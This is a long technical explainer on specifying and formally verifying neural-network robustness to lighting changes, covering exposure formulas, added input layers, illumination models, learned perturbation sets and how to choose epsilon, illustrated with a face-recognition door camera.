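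Halving the light therefore multiplies every stored value by about 0.73, and doubling it multiplies every value by about 1.37. The sensor cannot record more than its maximum, so any value above 1 becomes 1. Real cameras deviate from the power law, especially in very dark areas, and many adjust their processing to the scene. An engineer can check the formula by photographing a grey card at several known light levels.

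Cutting values off at 0 and 1 is known as clipping. Elboher and colleagues do not clip, which can cause two kinds of error. The verifier may report a counterexample with values that no camera can store. A proof may also fail to cover the overexposed pictures that the camera really takes, because the unclipped set contains a value of 1.2 where the camera stores 1. Clipping is easy to include, since Mohapatra and colleagues show that two ReLUs reproduce it exactly:

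clip(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1)

For z = 1.2 this gives 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, and for negative z both terms are 0.

### Two pixels and several verdicts

A made-up network with two inputs shows how much depends on the encoding. The original photograph has pixel values (0.6, 0.4), and the network accepts the face if the first value exceeds the second. The margin is the first value minus the second, here 0.2.

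| Encoding | Margin | The specification holds for |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift without clipping | 0.2 | every b |
| Uniform shift with clipping | 0.2, then less once a value reaches 0 or 1 | b between −0.6 and 0.6 |
| Contrast about any mean, without clipping | 0.2c | every positive c |
| Grey haze | 0.2(1 − h) | every h below 1 |
| Exposure with clipping | 0.2 · k^(1/2.2), then less once a value reaches 1 | up to about 7.5 times the light |
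| Pixel ball | 0.2 − 2ε at worst | ε below 0.1 |
| Dimming only the first pixel by a factor s | 0.6s − 0.4 | s above 2/3 |

The network withstands a lighting change of any size if the change is encoded as a uniform shift, but the pixel ball contains a counterexample at ε = 0.1, where both values can be 0.5.

Whether the counterexample matters depends on what the two pixels show. Light from one side can produce it if they show opposite cheeks, but only noise is likely to if they show the same cheek. The network compares the two pixels, so applying the same change to both cannot reverse its decision unless clipping makes them equal. Real image networks also rely heavily on differences between pixels, which may be why the Airbus classifier was much more sensitive to pixel balls than to shifts or contrast changes.

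### The added input layer

A verifier usually takes an interval for each pixel value as input, and such intervals describe a uniform shift poorly. If b lies between −0.1 and 0.1 in the two-pixel example, the first value lies in [0.5, 0.7] and the second in [0.3, 0.5]. These intervals form a pixel ball with ε = 0.1, which contains the counterexample (0.5, 0.5) even though no uniform shift produces it.

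Mohapatra and colleagues solved this with a tool called Semantify-NN. It places the function g in front of the network as one or more extra layers, so that the parameter becomes the input and the photograph becomes part of the weights. For a one-parameter change, the new layer has a single input neuron connected to every pixel neuron:

- For a uniform shift, the input is b, each weight is 1 and the bias of pixel i is x_i.
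- For contrast, the input is c, the weight is x_i − μ and the bias is μ.
- For haze, the input is h, the weight is C_i − x_i and the bias is x_i.
- For exposure, the input is k^(1/2.2), the weight is x_i and the bias is 0.

The verifier can treat the result like any other network. The earlier VNN-LIB query for the door camera needed 75,264 lines to bound the pixel values. With an added layer for a uniform shift of Anna's photograph, two lines are enough:

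```
(declare-network doorcam_anna_shift
  (declare-input  P real [1,1])
  (declare-output Y real [1,3]))

(assert (>= P[0,0] -0.1))
(assert (<= P[0,0] 0.1))

(assert (or (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,0])
            (>= Y[0,2] Y[0,0])))
```

The layer only helps if the verifier tracks that all pixels depend on the same b. Plain interval arithmetic loses this dependence after the first layer and ends up with the pixel ball again. A verifier that uses linear bounds stores the two values as 0.6 + b and 0.4 + b, so b cancels when it subtracts them, leaving 0.2.

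The photograph's pixel values are stored in the network's weights, so each photograph needs its own network file. Elboher and colleagues avoid this for the uniform shift by keeping the pixel values as inputs alongside b, which also lets the pixels vary within a small ball while b varies. The same approach does not work for contrast, because c would multiply pixel values that also vary, and most verifiers cannot handle a product of two variables.

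Mohapatra and colleagues measured the benefit on 200 test images per network. One of their experiments concerned lightness, which runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. For a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, they calculated the largest change in lightness that a verifier could prove safe, averaged over the images:

| Method | Largest lightness change proved safe |
|---|---|
| Converting the change to a pixel ball | 0.00043 |
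| Separate interval for each pixel value | 0.001 |
| Added layer | 0.047 |
| Added layer, with the range split into parts | 0.244 |

A grid search found wrong decisions at 0.263 on average, so the proofs with splitting covered almost the whole range in which the network was right. The pixel-ball method covered less than 0.2% of that range. Both methods used the same verifier and network, so an engineer who tried only the pixel ball would have concluded that the network was extremely fragile.

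### Splitting the range

Splitting the range helps because a verifier that uses linear bounds can't prove a set of images in one pass without also proving every mixture of them, such as the average of any two, as Mohapatra and colleagues prove. A uniform shift or an unclipped contrast change follows a straight line through the space of images, so the mixtures are already in the set, but a change of hue follows a curve. Mixing a picture with a copy whose colours have moved halfway round the colour wheel gives a grey picture, which a change of hue alone never produces. The verifier would have to prove the grey picture too, and may fail. If the engineer divides the range into short pieces, each piece is nearly straight and its mixtures stay close to real members of the set.

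The time then depends on the size of the pieces. The verifier fails on pieces that are too large, which wastes time, but making them too small leaves too many to verify. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022) presents VeeP, a program that adjusts the size as it runs. After each piece, VeeP records how long the proof took and how much margin remained. It fits one curve to the times and another to the margins, then picks the next piece so that the proof should succeed and cover as much of the range per second as possible. In one example, a brightness change of up to 0.2 on a photograph, VeeP started with pieces of 0.0001 and 0.001 and then moved to 0.0028.

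Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested VeeP on ranges that extended to the nearest wrong decision they could find. VeeP verified 96% of the range on average and took 29 minutes per image, while splitting the range into equal pieces verified 73% in about an hour. On a version of the image network AlexNet with about 600,000 neurons, VeeP verified 92% of the brightness range in 130 minutes on eight graphics processors, but this result comes from only ten images.

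Checking 1,000 photographs of employees at 29 minutes each would take one processor about 20 days. That is acceptable for a single test before installation but too slow if the supplier updates the network every week. VeeP supports at most two kinds of change at once, and it took 73 minutes per image on eight processors to check brightness and contrast together on a CIFAR-10 network. A more recent paper, *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025), merges brightness and contrast into a single formula, ψx + φ, and lets several changes affect different objects in the same picture.

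A lighting change with a single parameter may not need a verifier. If the camera stores 256 levels, a uniform shift of up to 0.1 in either direction produces only about 51 different images, because all the pixel values move up or down a level together. An engineer can run the network on each of the 51, and that is a complete proof. A contrast factor between 0.9 and 1.1 produces a few thousand images at most. Mohapatra and colleagues argue that nobody can test every value of a continuous parameter, since a failure could lie between any two test points. This is true if pixel values are real numbers, so the specification has to state that the changed image is rounded, which is realistic for stored pictures. With ten parameters of 50 steps each, there are about 10 to the power of 17 combinations, and a verifier is the only option.

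### Light from one side

Every one-parameter formula in the table changes grey pixels of equal value by the same amount, so none of them can brighten one cheek and darken the other, as a lamp on one side of the door can.

The simplest remedy is a bias field, a brightness factor that varies smoothly across and down the picture. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes the bias field benchmark that the 2026 competition reused. The benchmark puts a fully connected layer with 16 inputs in front of a CIFAR-10 network, and each input can vary by 0.06. The inputs are presumably the 4 × 4 = 16 coefficients of a polynomial that is cubic in both directions. Such a field can brighten the left cheek and darken the right one, but it depends only on the position in the picture, not on the shape of the face. Light from the left makes the right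 side of the nose dark and the cheek next to it bright again, and a smooth field cannot reproduce such abrupt changes.

Research on face recognition offers a better model. For a matte surface lit by a distant lamp, the light that reaches pixel i is

L_i = ρ_i · max(0, n_i · s)

Here ρ_i is the fraction of light the skin reflects, n_i is the direction the surface faces, and s is a vector that points towards the lamp, with length equal to the lamp's strength. The product n_i · s is largest when the surface faces the lamp directly. It is negative when the surface faces away, and the maximum then sets the light to 0. The contributions of several lamps add up.

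In 1998, Peter Belhumeur and David Kriegman showed that the images of an object in a fixed pose under all possible lighting form a convex cone, which they named the illumination cone. A convex cone is a set that contains the sum of any two of its members and any positive multiple of a member. The images have the first property because two sets of lamps can be on at once, and the second because lamps can be stronger or weaker. Belhumeur and Kriegman also showed that, for a convex matte object, as few as three suitable images determine the whole cone.

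The exact cone can have as many dimensions as the face has distinct surface directions, which would be thousands for a door-camera image. Ronen Basri and David Jacobs showed in 2003 that nine dimensions are nearly enough. A matte surface blurs the light that falls on it, because each point collects light from half of all directions, so fine detail in the lighting hardly affects the image. For a single distant lamp, the nine-dimensional approximation captures about 99% of the energy in the reflected light. An engineer can therefore write the lighting component as

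L′ = a_1B_1 + a_2B_2 + … + a_9B_9

where B_1 to B_9 are fixed basis images of Anna's face, and the numbers a_1 to a_9 are the parameters. This is a linear layer with nine inputs, or 27 if the red, green and blue light can vary separately. Not every combination of the nine numbers corresponds to real lamps, since some would require negative light. Further linear constraints can exclude most of these. Leaving the constraints out makes the component stricter than necessary, but any proof remains valid.

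The two-pixel example works here as well if the values stand for amounts of light. Suppose that the left lamp alone gives (0.5, 0.1) and the right lamp alone gives (0.1, 0.3), so that both together give the original (0.6, 0.4). With strengths a_1 and a_2, the margin is

m = (0.5a_1 + 0.1a_2) − (0.1a_1 + 0.3a_2) = 0.4a_1 − 0.2a_2

The network accepts the face as long as the left lamp's strength a_1 is more than half the right lamp's strength a_2. If the right lamp stays at full strength and the left one drops to half, both values are 0.35 and the network no longer accepts the face. The engineer can ask the site manager whether the left lamp ever gets that weak.

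The nine-dimensional model assumes that the face is convex and matte and that the lamps are far away. The only shadows it includes are on surfaces that face away from the lamp, so it omits the shadow that a nose casts on the cheek. It also omits the highlights on oily skin and glasses, which move with the lamp and the viewpoint. A lamp beside the camera is not distant, so it lights the nose more strongly than the ears.

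The company can avoid some of these errors by photographing an employee with one lamp on at a time. Light adds up regardless of the surface, so combinations of these photographs are accurate even in cast shadows and highlights, provided that the lamps and the face don't move. This method suits fixed lamps but not the sun, which moves. Mixing a picture taken at nine o'clock with one taken at eleven gives two faint shadows of the nose, while a real picture taken at ten has one dark shadow between them.

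Gamma causes a further difficulty because the sums apply to light, not to stored values. If each of two lamps alone gives a stored value of 0.50, both together give about 0.69, not 1.00. The added layer therefore has to calculate the sum first, then apply the power 1/2.2 and the clipping. The power function is not a ReLU, so the verifier has to enclose it between straight lines, much as it does with neurons. Alternatively, the supplier could train the network on images without gamma, which would make the lighting layer linear except for the clipping.

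### Sets defined by another network

Some changes have no convenient formula, such as the shadow of a cap or light reflected from a passing van. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, learn the set from examples instead. They collect pairs of pictures that show the same scene before and after a change, and train a generator g that turns the first picture into the second according to a short code z. The perturbation set contains everything the generator produces from codes up to a certain length:

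S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

The epsilon here measures the length of the code and has nothing to do with pixel values.

For lighting, they used photographs of about a thousand scenes under 25 different lightings each. To check the result, they searched the set for the image closest to each real photograph. The remaining difference, called the approximation error, averaged 0.006 on test scenes. They give mean squared error as an example of a suitable measure. If 0.006 is a mean squared error on pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical pixel value is off by its square root, about 0.08, which is more than twice the radius of the pixel balls that are often hard to verify. The generator may capture the overall lighting well, but the set does not contain the real photographs themselves.

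Wong and Kolter then trained networks to label each pixel with its material, such as wood or metal, and attacked them by searching the learned set for the worst lighting. At the largest radius, a network trained directly on the photographs under all lightings labeled 27.1% of pixels correctly, and one trained against worst cases from the learned set labeled 35.4% correctly. On real photographs under varied lighting, the first network scored 45.2% and the second 41.7%. Training against the learned set therefore improved accuracy under the worst lighting the attack found but reduced accuracy on real photographs. The attack results do not prove robustness, and the experiment did not involve faces.

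A verifier can use such a set by placing the generator in front of the network, as with a lighting formula. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) did this for changes such as brightness, contrast and fog on small images. The main problem was that generators usually end in an S-shaped function, which most verifiers at the time could enclose only loosely. The paper's method starts with a loose enclosure and tightens it to exclude each false counterexample until it finds a proof or a real counterexample.

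Wu and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. They argue that counterexamples reduce the problem, because an engineer can look at the image and judge whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. This helps, but only when verification fails. A successful proof provides no image to inspect, so an engineer who relies on it will not notice that the generator never produced a strong shadow.

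Hanspal and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, explain how this can happen. Their method and its predecessors use an encoder, which turns an image into a code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an image. They define three kinds of set in the space of codes:

- A segment is the path between the codes of two images, for example Anna in daylight and Anna under the lamp.
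- An axis varies only those numbers in the code that represent one attribute, such as glasses or a beard.
- A region is a small ball around the code of one image.

A set of codes is loose if some of them decode to images without the intended change, and incomplete if it omits codes for some images that have it. The decoder also introduces errors. If it cannot render light from the side, every code produces an evenly lit face, and the verifier may report that the network is robust to side light because the set it checked contains no side-lit images.

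Hanspal and Lomuscio remove the decoder from the proof. They build an invertible encoder on top of the network's own early layers, so the verifier can map the set of codes back to the network's internal features and analyse only the remaining layers. This is faster and no longer depends on the quality of the decoder's images. The set can still be loose or incomplete, and they measure both problems by experiment. Another objection is that part of the network under test helps to define the specification. They reply that one can regard those early layers as a separate encoder. The objection still has some force, because if the early layers lose the detail that distinguishes Anna from Ben in poor light, a set based on their output cannot restore it.

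Xie, Kersting and Neider, in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use a second network to recognise the relevant images and not to generate them. They call it a specification network. Their example is a car that must brake at stop signs:

if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

The network g detects stop signs, and the network f controls the car. For the door, g could detect "Anna's face in poor light", and the specification would require f to match any such image to Anna. The specification would then cover all images that g recognises, not just those near one photograph.

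Xie and colleagues proved a property of this kind for all their traffic-sign networks, but suspect that it held vacuously. They had shrunk the images to 16 × 16 pixels, and the specification network probably never detected its target sign, so the condition never applied. On handwritten digits, the verifier found a counterexample in every case except one that timed out. An engineer can guard against vacuous proofs by first using the verifier to find an image on which g outputs yes, and then looking at it. Xie and colleagues also recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid shared errors.

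### Whether pixel-ball proofs are still worth having

With so many closer descriptions of lighting available, a company might wonder why anyone still verifies pixel balls. Paterson and colleagues provide evidence that the two kinds of test can disagree. They trained small networks to read speed-limit signs and determined for individual photographs how large a pixel ball, and how dense a haze, each network could withstand. Three of their photographs show the pattern:

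| Photograph | Change | Network 1A fails from | Network 1B fails from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Pixel ball | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 4 | Haze | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 114 | Pixel ball | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 114 | Haze | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | Pixel ball | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 47 | Haze | 0.592 | 0.752 |

On photograph 4, network 1B looks better than 1A on the pixel ball but does worse in haze. On photograph 114, the two tie on the pixel ball, but 1A withstands twice as much haze. The pixel-ball figures are coarse, with only three different values among the six photographs that Paterson and colleagues list, so the reversal on photograph 4 rests on a very small difference. There is stronger evidence that networks can tie on the pixel ball yet differ by a factor of two in haze. White haze of density 0.6 raises a pixel value from 0.20 to 0.68, which is far outside any pixel ball that these networks could withstand.

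The haze figures also need careful interpretation. In the same study, the convolutional networks hardly ever misread one of the speed limits in haze, because they assigned that speed limit to a completely blank image. Similarly, if a closed-list door camera identifies a blank picture as Ben, Ben's photographs could appear very robust to haze while everyone else's fail. For all 30 photographs that Paterson and colleagues checked with both methods, formal proof and simple testing gave the same haze limit, which supports the view that testing is largely adequate when there is only one parameter.

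Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend the pixel ball and its relatives. They set out two objections. The set is too weak, because real changes are not limited to tiny differences in pixel values. It is also too strong, because it lets every pixel vary independently, which would require complete control over the input. They nevertheless regard this kind of robustness as a minimum requirement for security-critical systems, and give several reasons:

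- Methods developed for the pixel ball carry over to other changes, since engineers can put the parameters of a rotation or a similar change in a ball of their own.
- Nobody can formally define similarity between images in general. If a second network judges similarity, an attacker may be able to fool both networks at once.
- Networks that are robust to small pixel changes tend to be more robust to other changes as well.

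The first reason is sound, and Semantify-NN is a good example of it, but it justifies research on pixel-ball methods more than a pixel-ball specification for a particular door. The second reason is true of similarity in general, but a company that only cares about exposure or haze has a formula for those changes and does not need a general definition of similarity.

The evidence on the third reason is mixed. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) cites work showing that robustness to small pixel changes does not necessarily carry over to spatial changes. Wong and Kolter tested several CIFAR-10 networks against the worst cases in a learned set of blur, weather and similar corruptions. At a medium radius, an ordinary network classified 17.8% of images correctly, one trained against pixel balls 50.7%, and one trained against the learned set itself 66.1%.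 They caution that the methods had different aims and training data. Still, training against pixel balls seems to help considerably with other changes, and training against the right set seems to help more.

Unlike a proof for any of the lighting formulas, a pixel-ball proof covers every change that moves no pixel value by more than ε, including cast shadows, highlights and changes nobody thought of. But these changes have to be very small. With ε = 0.03, a picture that contains white areas leaves the ball once it loses more than about 6% of its light. The company would also learn little about lighting from a failed pixel-ball proof, since the counterexample may be a pattern of noise. It could therefore use a small pixel ball for sensor noise and minor unforeseen changes, and a formula with few parameters for each large change in lighting.

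*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) raises the more basic objection that local robustness always fails somewhere, because any network that gives more than one answer has inputs close to the border between two answers. This applies equally to haze, exposure and learned sets, so it is no reason to prefer one encoding. Proofs on a random sample of photographs are still informative. Mangal and colleagues show that, apart from sampling error, the network's accuracy when every image undergoes the worst change in the ball is at least the share of images on which it is both right and provably robust. This holds if the changes never alter the true answer and images with different true answers are at least 2ε apart.

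## Choosing epsilon

Each encoding of a lighting change has at least one number that an engineer must choose, such as ε for the pixel ball or the range of k for exposure. This number determines how much a proof guarantees. Almost any network passes with ε = 0.0001, and no closed-list camera can pass for every employee with ε = 0.5. The engineer has to know what the number measures before looking for a sensible value.

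### Pixel values and amounts of light

With a gamma of 2.2, doubling the light multiplies every stored value by about 1.37. This increases bright pixels' values by much more than dark ones', while ε is the same for all pixels. The last column below uses ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the value researchers use most often for small colour photographs.

| Stored value | After doubling the light | Change | Extra light that stays within 8/255 |
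|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.137 | 0.037 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.185 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 1 (clipped) | 0.1 | 8% |

At mid-grey, a pixel change of 8/255 corresponds to about a fifth of a doubling of the light. To cover a change in lighting, ε must be at least as large as the biggest change in any pixel. When the light doubles, a pixel at 0.73 changes most, rising to 1, and when the light halves, a pixel at 1 changes most, falling to 0.73. A pixel ball that covers one doubling or halving therefore needs ε = 0.27, almost nine times the usual 8/255.

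A second source of error is the scale of the input. Many image networks receive standardised values, which their software computes by subtracting a mean from each pixel value between 0 and 1 and dividing by a standard deviation, often 0.229 for the red channel. On the standardised scale, 8/255 becomes 0.031 / 0.229 = 0.137. If an engineer writes 0.031 into a query whose inputs are already standardised, the proof only covers changes of 0.031 × 0.229 = 0.007 in the picture, which is less than two of the camera's 256 levels. The verifier's output does not reveal the mistake. The opposite error, using 0.137 on the scale from 0 to 1, allows changes of almost 35 levels, so the verifier will probably find a counterexample and make a good network look fragile. The simplest protection is to make standardisation the first layer of the network, so that the specification refers to ordinary pixel values.

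Rounding epsilon can also change which pictures a specification covers. Papers often write 8/255 as 0.031, but 0.031 × 255 is 7.9, so a ball of that radius leaves out every stored picture in which a pixel changes by exactly eight levels. Competition organisers used to accept counterexamples slightly outside the permitted inputs. Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers stopped in 2026 because this tolerance can turn a true specification into a false one.

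### Convention and what a tool can prove

Copying an ε from the literature is easiest, but published values mostly reflect what researchers could achieve on each dataset rather than how much the light varies. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) lists typical values of 0.1 for handwritten digits, 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and for photographs of house numbers, and 0.005 for a selection of larger photographs from ImageNet. The value for handwritten digits is twenty times the value for ImageNet, and a difference in lighting is not a plausible explanation.

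Using the same ε as everyone else makes results comparable. With a small ε, people hardly notice the change to the image, so the correct answer stays the same. Neither advantage depends on the light at a staff entrance. In the verification competition, each problem consists of a network, an image, a value of ε and a time limit, which the proposer sets. The time limits in a benchmark can total at most six hours, so proposers have a reason to choose values of ε for which a tool can settle each problem in minutes.

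The largest ε that a verifier can prove is also a poor target, because it depends on the verifier as well as the network. Semantify-NN, for instance, extended the provable range of lightness several hundredfold without changing the network. The largest provable value is useful for describing what has been achieved, but the company still has to compare it with the ε required for the door.

### Measurements at the door

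The company can measure how large epsilon needs to be for this door. An engineer fixes the camera in its final position, puts a mannequin and a grey card where employees stand, and photographs them in normal light and in every condition on the site manager's list. If the door camera adjusts its exposure automatically in use, it should also do so for these photographs.

Suppose the grey card has the value 0.50 in normal light, 0.36 on the darkest evening and 0.66 on the brightest day. The exposure formula then gives

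k = (0.36 / 0.50)^2.2 ≈ 0.49 and k = (0.66 / 0.50)^2.2 ≈ 1.84

so the component should cover k from 0.49 to 1.84. A pixel ball for the same evening would have to allow for a white collar that falls from 0.95 to 0.68, which requires ε = 0.27.

The same photographs show whether the formula is adequate. The engineer applies the measured k to the normal picture and subtracts the result from the real evening picture. If the difference is small and looks like noise, a small pixel ball can cover it. If one cheek of the mannequin is still off by 0.15, the light has also changed direction, and the company needs a component for that change.

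A mannequin is better than an employee for this purpose because people move. If a head shifts by one pixel, the value of a pixel at the hairline can jump from 0.1 to 0.7, and the engineer would mistake the movement for a lighting change.

For a single quantity, such as how far the light falls below normal, the company needs 59 pairs of photographs to be 95% confident that the largest fall it has measured covers at least 95% of conditions. This is because the chance that n independent measurements all miss the most extreme 5% of conditions is 0.95^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. Covering 99% of conditions with the same confidence takes 299 pairs. These numbers hold only if the engineer picks the times at random over the whole period of use, since 59 pairs from one afternoon in June contain almost no information about December. The measurements also can't account for later changes,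 such as a lamp that the landlord installs next year.

### Camera tolerances

A pixel ball is a more natural model for sensor noise than for lighting, because noise changes pixels independently of each other. Suppose the noise is normally distributed and the manufacturer specifies a standard deviation of 0.005, a little over one level out of 255. A single value rarely changes by more than four standard deviations, but a door-camera picture has 37,632 values, so on average two or three of them will. For 99% of pictures to lie inside the ball, ε has to be about 5.15 standard deviations, which is 0.026 or 6.6/255.

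The conventional 8/255 is a reasonable value for a camera with moderate noise, although researchers did not choose it for that reason. If the noise quadruples at night, the ball needs a radius of about 0.10, and robustness is far harder to prove at that size. Video compression also spreads errors over blocks of pixels, so measuring the noise is safer than relying on a data sheet. Neither 8/255 nor 0.10 covers changes in the light itself.

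### Scores for face-image quality

The standard ISO/IEC 29794-5 defines measures of how suitable a face picture is for recognition. OFIQ, open-source software from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, calculates them as scores from 0 to 100. Several measures concern light, including average brightness, underexposure, overexposure and how evenly light falls on the two sides of the face.

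A quality score does not correspond directly to an ε, because many different pictures share the same score. But an engineer can darken Anna's photograph step by step, calculate the score each time, and end the range to verify at the k where the score falls below the company's minimum. The door software can calculate the same score for every picture it takes, so the company would know when the light leaves the range. If the software rejects Anna's picture as too dark, however, the original requirement has still failed. The company should therefore use a quality score as a limit only if it has agreed what happens below it, for example that the camera switches on a lamp and tries again.

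### What people can still recognise

Hu and colleagues derive the range from human performance, on the principle that a change that does not affect people's decisions should not affect the software's either. This suits a company replacing a guard with a camera, since the guard coped with dusk and low sun.

Hu and colleagues applied their eight kinds of change to ImageNet photographs and prepared 1,000 pairs of original and changed pictures for each kind. About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, to make the comparison with a machine fair, and decided whether it contained a car. Five people judged each picture, which gave 80,000 decisions, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. A second experiment used four of the changes on the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures.

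Since the same adjustment can improve one picture and spoil another, Hu and colleagues measure visual change, Δv, on a scale from 0 to 1:

- If people cannot see the change, or if it improves the picture, Δv is 0.
- Otherwise Δv = 1 − VIF, where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing measure of how much of the original picture's information survives.

In one of their examples, a brightened photograph has a Δv of 0.507 and a badly defocused one 0.985.

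To find the threshold, the researchers sorted the pairs by Δv, divided the scale into equal intervals and smoothed the results. They then used a one-sided binomial test to compare people's accuracy in each interval with their accuracy on the originals. The threshold is the first interval in which the probability that accuracy has dropped reaches 5%. Elsewhere they describe it as the point where accuracy drops significantly, which would normally require much stronger evidence of a drop and so allow larger changes. Anyone who repeats the experiment has to choose between these two rules. The researchers used the same method to find a second threshold for whether people still gave the same answer as on the original, with the least changed 5% of pictures as the baseline.

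| Change | Accuracy holds up to Δv | Answers stay the same up to Δv |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour channels (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |

People tolerated very large changes in most cases. The accuracy thresholds were lower for the CIFAR-10 pictures, for example 0.78 for brightness and 0.63 for contrast.

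Hu and colleagues then tested 13 networks, seven trained on CIFAR-10 and six on ImageNet, and none satisfied the requirements with 95% confidence. This result sounds worse than it is, because a network can fail the test without losing any accuracy. The test draws 200 batches of 50 pictures, changes them at random within the tolerated range, and estimates how much accuracy the network loses. A network passes if its estimated loss plus 1.645 standard deviations is at most zero. ResNet50 lost 0.45 percentage points under Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.61, so its result was 0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 = 1.45. To pass with that standard deviation, it needed to be a full percentage point more accurate on the noisy pictures than on the originals. For brightness, the ImageNet networks lost only 0.1 to 0.4 points, while the CIFAR-10 networks lost 1.8 to 3.7, a more serious loss.

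Because the test relies on sampling, a network could pass despite rare failures, such as on one employee at one particular brightness. A verifier would find such a failure, but it needs a range for a parameter such as k, and Δv is not a parameter. The engineer therefore has to convert the threshold separately for each photograph by changing k until Δv reaches 0.87. This can give odd results on a dark photograph, since brightening may at first improve the picture and leave Δv at 0.

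The company should not copy the numbers. Hu and colleagues warn that the thresholds do not carry over to a different kind of picture, although they found similar curves when they repeated the analysis on random subsets of their own pictures. Telling a car from other objects is also easier than telling Anna from her sister. The company could run its own experiment with guards who know the staff, but it should not be too small. If the rule requires a significant drop, an experiment with ten colleagues and a few pictures of each will rarely show one, and the tolerated range will be too large.

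### When the set reaches another person

These sources all suggest a minimum size for the set. The size also has an upper limit, because the set must not contain pictures whose correct answer is different. For example, a proof that every picture in the set matches Anna is harmful if one of them shows Ben.

Yang and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are in common datasets. For each picture, they found the nearest picture of a different class, using the largest difference in any pixel value as the distance. The smallest such distance in the CIFAR-10 training set was 0.212. If the smallest distance in a dataset is 2r, there is a classifier that labels every picture in it correctly and stays correct when each pixel changes by at most r. This classifier picks the class of the nearest picture in the dataset. A picture of class A is at distance 0 from A and at least 2r from every other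 class. Changing it by at most r leaves it within r of A and at least r from the others, so A is still at least as close as any other class. For CIFAR-10, this allows ε up to about 0.106, more than three times the usual 0.031.

Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict at the usual values of ε. The theorem guarantees that a suitable classifier exists, but not that anyone can train it. It also applies to all possible pictures, whereas the distances come from a sample. Adding pictures to the sample can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives a smallest distance of 0.27 for CIFAR-10, but from only 10,000 pictures. A single photograph mistakenly filed under two names reduces the smallest distance to zero. Such errors are rare in research datasets.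 *OCCAM* (2024) reports four duplicates with conflicting labels among 40,000 pictures from Tiny ImageNet. A company should still check its enrolment photographs for them.

*Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) uses half the smallest distance as the test value, and notes that this value is not based on physical knowledge, such as which changes people can see. This is a sensible way to compare networks on one dataset, but it uses the upper limit on epsilon as the value networks are required to meet.

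Half the distance is too large even as an upper limit. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered handwritten digits within a pixel ball so that people would read a different digit. They counted an attempt as successful if at least about 70% of the people they asked agreed on the new digit.

| ε | Success with an automatic method | Success by hand |
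|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Yang and colleagues found that the smallest distance between different digits was 0.737, half of which is about 0.37. Yet at ε = 0.3, people saw a different digit in about a quarter of the altered pictures. The ε-ball contains far more pictures than the dataset, and some of those missing from the dataset look like another digit. One network was proven to keep the right label for 87% of test digits at ε = 0.4. On the hand-altered pictures, it agreed with people in only 12% of cases. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed wrong answers because the network had to keep the original label even when people saw a different digit.

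### Whether a lighting-sized ball contains other people

An old result suggests that faces have this problem badly. Adini, Moses and Ullman (1997), in *Face Recognition*, photographed 25 men without glasses or beards, once with a lamp on the left and once with it on the right. In the unprocessed pictures, each man's two pictures differed more from each other than his picture did from those of the other men in the same light. A system that picked the closest picture would have failed on all 25. The team also tried 107 ways of processing the pictures, such as extracting edges, and the best still failed on 20% of the faces. People who had learned the faces recognised more than 97% of new pictures.

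It seems to follow that a pixel ball around Anna's left-lit picture, if it is large enough to include her right-lit picture, must also include Ben. This would be true if Adini and colleagues had measured the largest difference in any pixel, as a pixel ball does. But their basic measure was the average difference over the face, and the two measures can disagree. Here is an invented case:

| Comparison | Differences | Average | Largest |
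|---|---|---|---|
| Anna lit from the left and from the right | 0.20 everywhere | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Anna and Ben in the same light | 0.05 in 95% of pixels, 0.60 in the rest | 0.08 | 0.60 |

On average, Anna's two pictures differ more from each other than her picture differs from Ben's. But a ball with ε = 0.20 contains her right-lit picture and not Ben's, because their eyebrows and hairlines are in different places, which makes some pixels differ by more than 0.20. So the conclusion does not follow from the 1997 experiment. It may still be true at a particular door, since a hard shadow can also change skin from 0.7 to 0.1. The company can check this by calculating the largest differences between its own photographs.

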